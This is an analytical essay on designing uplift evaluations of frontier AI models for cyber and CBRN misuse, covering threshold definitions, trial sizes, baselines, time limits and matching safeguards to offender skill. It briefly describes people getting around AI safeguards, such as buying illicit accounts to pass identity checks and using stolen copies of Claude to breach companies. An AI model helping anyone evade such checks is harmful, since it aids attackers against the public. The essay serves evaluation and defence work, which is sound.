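None of the OpenAI or Amazon thresholds singles out state groups, although such groups carried out some of the best-documented AI-assisted intrusions. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to specify how skilled they assume attackers are, from novices to advanced persistent threat groups.

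These policies also focus on catastrophes. One example of severe harm in OpenAI's legal framework is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Ten thousand separate attacks costing $1 million each would cause $10 billion in losses, but no single attack would come close to $1 billion. Fake nudes made by schoolchildren, probably the clearest case of AI creating new offenders, would not count as severe harm either.

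### What an average hides

Suppose 100 people try an attack that takes a week of work. Without AI, ten can complete it, and the other 90 get stuck after 40% of the steps. The table shows possible results with three AI models.

| | People who can finish | Attacks per week | Average share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 | 46% |
| A model that enables ten more people to finish | 20 | 20 | 52% |
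| A model that halves the time of the ten who could already finish | 10 | 20 | 46% |
| A model that gets the other 90 to 50% of the steps | 10 | 10 | 55% |

Two of the models double average output, from 0.1 attacks per person per week to 0.2, but only one creates capable offenders. An evaluator measuring average output could not tell the two apart. An evaluator measuring the average share of steps would worry most about the last model, which adds no attacks.

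A useful evaluation therefore reports how many people finished and how long they took, as well as the average. Step scores are still worth having because they show where people get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum recommends finding the steps that hold attackers back most, so that companies can focus on preventing models from helping with them.

### Amazon's threshold test

Amazon used to rely heavily on scoring its models' answers. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes its previous evaluation, in which experts graded responses to 120 biology prompts. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. These scores show that the model knew a lot, but they don't measure whether a novice could use that knowledge.

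Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, propose a stricter procedure in which evaluators decide before the study who counts as a non-expert, which attacks to cover and how large an improvement would matter. They tried it with 527 participants, who wrote attack plans from the point of view of a fictional attacker with a fixed budget. One group had a search engine and another had an unreleased AI model. A third group wrote plans with a search engine on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Experts scored each step and each whole plan without knowing which plans involved AI.

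The model gives "material uplift" under this procedure if it raises the average on at least one measure by a statistically significant amount that is also at least 10% of the scale. The improvement has to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological attacks, mainly in the technical parts of plans written from scratch. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model scored below the thresholds in a repeat test.

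Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an awkward result. The comparison group was also useful. Experts rated the instruction in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans as equal to an expert's or better, yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift over a search engine. An evaluation of the model's output alone would have missed this.

However, the 10% rule suits common successes better than rare ones. If a model raised the average chance that an attempted attack succeeds from 1% to 5%, the same number of attempts would produce five times as many successful attacks. Measured in percentage points, the increase would be only four, which is below the rule's threshold.

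In the test of revised plans, the people who used AI also had up to four more hours to work on their plans. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. A fourth group that spent the second day revising with only a search engine would separate the effect of AI from the effect of the extra time.

Gupta and colleagues also test whether AI-assisted plans are reliable, by comparing experts' estimates of their chances of success with the record of real plots. Of 387 past chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 214 (55%) led to its use and 11 (3%) caused at least 100 casualties. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted chemical plans an average 11% chance of delivering the weapon and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties. If both estimates were right, nearly every delivery would cause at least 100 casualties, whereas about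 5% of the real ones did (11 of 214). The fictional attackers targeted large public events, which would raise that share, but probably not to nearly 100%. The test also leaves out plans written without AI, some of which might have passed too.

### Whom to test

Gupta and colleagues tested only people with a little relevant education. For biology, participants needed at least one college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. This rules out biology graduates as too skilled, yet they are the sort of person Anthropic gave as an example in its threshold. A model could pass one company's test and fail the other's simply because the companies define "non-expert" differently.

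The study excludes more skilled people on the grounds that they can already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. But a control group prevents this, because existing skill raises scores both with and without AI. It is also doubtful that these people already have that ability. In Anthropic's trial, biologists with doctorates made critical errors in every plan, even with Mythos Preview's help.

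In the ransomware arithmetic, partly skilled people gained 54 percentage points from help with five steps, much more than novices or experts did. An evaluation that excludes them may miss the largest increase in capable offenders. Experts matter because the productivity effect applies to people who can already finish without AI. If almost nobody in the study can do that, an evaluator can hardly measure how much faster AI makes such people.

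Evaluations should compare performance with and without AI separately for novices, partly skilled people and experts, because a combined average could hide differences between them. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier CBRN studies. In one, from 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The hardest decision is whether to include people with no relevant training. Gupta and colleagues exclude them because such people could not act on the model's guidance. That is reasonable for laboratory work, but less so for hacking, where an AI agent can carry out the steps itself.

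### How many participants?

Suppose 1% of novices can complete an attack without AI and 5% can with it. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is

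n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0475) / 0.0016 ≈ 280

The trial therefore needs about 560 people, and about three would finish in the group without AI and 14 in the group with it. The approximation behind this total is rough when so few people succeed, and a more cautious calculation gives about 660. If people dropped out as often as in Active Site's laboratory trial, the organisers would have to recruit nearly 800.

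Active Site's study had 153 participants in total. Amazon's had more but divided them among four kinds of weapon, which left 35 to 49 people in each group. Neither study could reliably have detected a rise from 1% to 5%.

Detecting a larger change takes far fewer participants. If AI raised the success rate of partly skilled people from 20% to 40%, about 80 per group would be enough. This is another reason to test partly skilled people, especially when a company has only a few weeks before a release.

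An evaluator can also save money by testing steps separately and starting everyone at each step with the previous one done correctly, so that more people reach the difficult late steps. But the same people should attempt all the steps, because averages from different people can't safely be multiplied. At least some participants should also attempt the whole attack from start to finish, since joining the steps is part of the work.

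### Time and persistence

A time limit can make a productivity effect look like new capability. Suppose someone needs 12 hours to complete an attack without AI and six with it. In an eight-hour trial, this person fails without AI and succeeds with it, so AI appears to have created a new offender, even though the same person would have succeeded without it given more time. The hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues had an eight-hour limit, and Amazon's participants had six hours on the first day.

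The best way to tell whether AI makes more people capable or only saves time is to let participants work for longer and record the share who have finished at each point. If AI only saves time, the group without it will eventually catch up, but if it makes more people capable, a gap will remain however long the trial lasts. Real trials end too soon to confirm this, but a gap that is closing at the end suggests that AI is saving time, while one that is still growing suggests that it is making more people capable.

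Evaluators should also record how many times people try each step and when they give up. In the ransomware example, one retry per step helped the novice about as much as AI help with five steps, so a model that keeps beginners trying could create offenders without teaching them much. Paying participants by the hour hides this effect because it rewards them for staying. A fixed payment, with permission to leave at any time and a bonus for finishing, would come closer to an offender's situation.

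### Choosing the baseline

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Gupta and colleagues gave their control group a search engine. They also quote Meta's baseline, which includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI.

An uplift evaluation can compare a new model with the tools available at a fixed date, which measures everything AI has added since then, or with a baseline that includes existing AI, which measures only what the new model adds. The second comparison can miss a gradual increase. If each of five successive models makes novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the one before, no single release looks dramatic, but together they raise a 1% success rate to 7.6%. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model adds, but someone also has to track the total.

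For cybercrime, the baseline should also include what a beginner could buy. Researchers could give everyone in the trial, with or without AI, the same budget to spend in a mock market that offers hacking tools, rented ransomware and access to networks at realistic prices.

One might expect this to shrink the measured uplift, and for booters it would. But purchases can also make AI more useful. In the ransomware example, a novice had a 50% chance at each of eight steps, and AI raised five of them to 95%. Suppose that a rented service also raises the steps it covers to 95%:

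| What people can buy | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | 10% |
| Help with the same five steps | 10% | 10% |
| Help with the other three steps | 3% | 66% |

A trial that offers only a search engine can overstate or understate what AI adds, because offenders can also buy help on the market. AI adds nothing if they can buy what it provides, but if they can buy what it lacks, such as laundering, the gain from AI grows from about 9 percentage points to 64.

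### From a trial to a forecast

A trial measures what people can do, while a forecast of crime also needs to know how many of them will try. The product of offenders, attempts, success rate and harm is best worked out separately for each level of skill. In this example, novices and partly skilled people make one attempt a year, while each expert goes from nine successful attacks a year to 18:

| Group | People who try | Success without AI | Success with AI | Attacks without AI | Attacks with AI |
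|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 100 | 500 |
| Partly skilled | 500 | 20% | 40% | 100 | 200 |
| Experts | 100 | 9 a year each | 18 a year each | 900 | 1,800 |

Attacks rise from 1,100 to 2,500, and experts account for 900 of the 1,400 extra attacks. If 100,000 novices tried instead of 10,000, the novices alone would add 4,000. The trial results would be the same either way. The answer depends on how many people try, which is usually the figure we know least about.

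Murray and colleagues' model of cyberattacks includes all four factors, and a trial could replace its simulated experts' guesses about success rates. Police records, such as those on LockBit, can help estimate the number of offenders and attempts, at least for crimes that already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters estimated the likelihood of an outbreak directly from laboratory results, without separately stating how many attackers they assumed. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm, but does not mention a separate estimate of how many people might try to cause it.

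The database of past plots that Gupta and colleagues used could supply another input. It contains 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, of which 23 led to its use. If AI doubled the success rate and nothing else changed, there would be 46 uses. But people who used to think such an attack was beyond them might also start to plot. If the number of plots doubled as well, there would be 92 uses. If the new plotters were less capable, the success rate could fall while the number of attacks rose, so a threshold based on the success rate alone would not detect the increase.

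### Matching safeguards to the effect

OpenAI requires safeguards of the same "High" standard before it releases a model that helps novices make weapons or one that helps hackers scale up. The specific safeguards should probably differ, because refusals mainly hinder novices. Against experts who want to attack more targets, it makes more sense to limit how much one customer can do, look for multiple accounts that belong to the same person, and investigate anyone whose agents are working on many unrelated companies at once.

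Identity checks also burden newcomers more than established offenders. Suppose an offender gets around a check by buying an illicit account for $600, the highest price ReliaQuest saw for one with fewer restrictions. For the operator who attacked 1,200 online shops, that would add 50 cents per target and raise the AI cost of each successful break-in from $50 to $56. Someone who wants to attack a single website would pay the whole $600 for that one target. The check might therefore deter many curious beginners but hardly affect a large criminal business.

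Companies can also restrict who gets a model. In November 2026, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, which it offers to defenders through a trusted-access programme. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's commitment to access controls, security measures and classifiers that screen for misuse once a model reaches the company's chemical and biological thresholds. Limited release can reduce both effects if offenders can't get approved accounts or copy the model.

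The main objection is that experienced offenders will get around safeguards or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Safeguards would then stop only amateurs. That would still help a lot where amateurs are the main danger, as with fake nudes and perhaps biological weapons. It would help much less against ransomware, where a few experienced people do much of the damage.

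But non-experts use stolen access too. The apparently unskilled man who breached 14 companies used other people's copies of Claude. Identity checks on new customers would not have stopped him, though monitoring activity on those accounts might have. Theft of the model itself would be worse because no company could monitor the copy. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, reports that Google DeepMind has raised its security standard for misuse risks to guard against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

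Evaluators can test how much the objection matters by adding two groups to a trial, one using the new model with its safeguards on and the other using the best open-weight model. If people with the open-weight model do as well as those with the unprotected new model, restricting the new one prevents little. If they do much worse, the safeguards withhold help that offenders can't easily get elsewhere. With 280 people per group, the four groups would need 1,120 participants, so a company would have to pay for a much bigger trial or settle for detecting only larger differences.

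### When an agent does the work

A more basic objection is that the user's skill may soon stop mattering. In RAND's follow-up to the hacking trial, an AI agent solved every challenge without expert guidance. If a novice and an expert can get the same result by typing the same sentence, evaluators have little reason to recruit hundreds of novices and could test the agent alone.

Testing models without human help would be much cheaper. Running RAND's agent on the full set of challenges cost less than $20, so 280 runs would cost at most about $5,600. Evaluators could therefore measure even very low success rates and repeat the test for every new model. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking already depends on what a model can do without human help.

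Judging from the recovered logs, skill still seems to matter outside the test environment, because people have to choose worthwhile targets, notice when the AI invents results and turn access into money. Evaluators can find out when this changes by giving novices and experts the same agent and comparing how they do. If novices do as well as experts at a particular offence, evaluators can stop recruiting people for tests of it and rely on the agent's results.

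Whether an agent creates new offenders or makes existing ones more productive depends on the user's skill. Suppose anyone can complete an attack with an agent 66% of the time. An expert who could already do it 43% of the time becomes more productive, while a novice who had almost no chance becomes able to commit a new crime. The agent's score is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who wants to predict the number of new offenders also needs to know what people could do without the agent and how many of them would want to use it.
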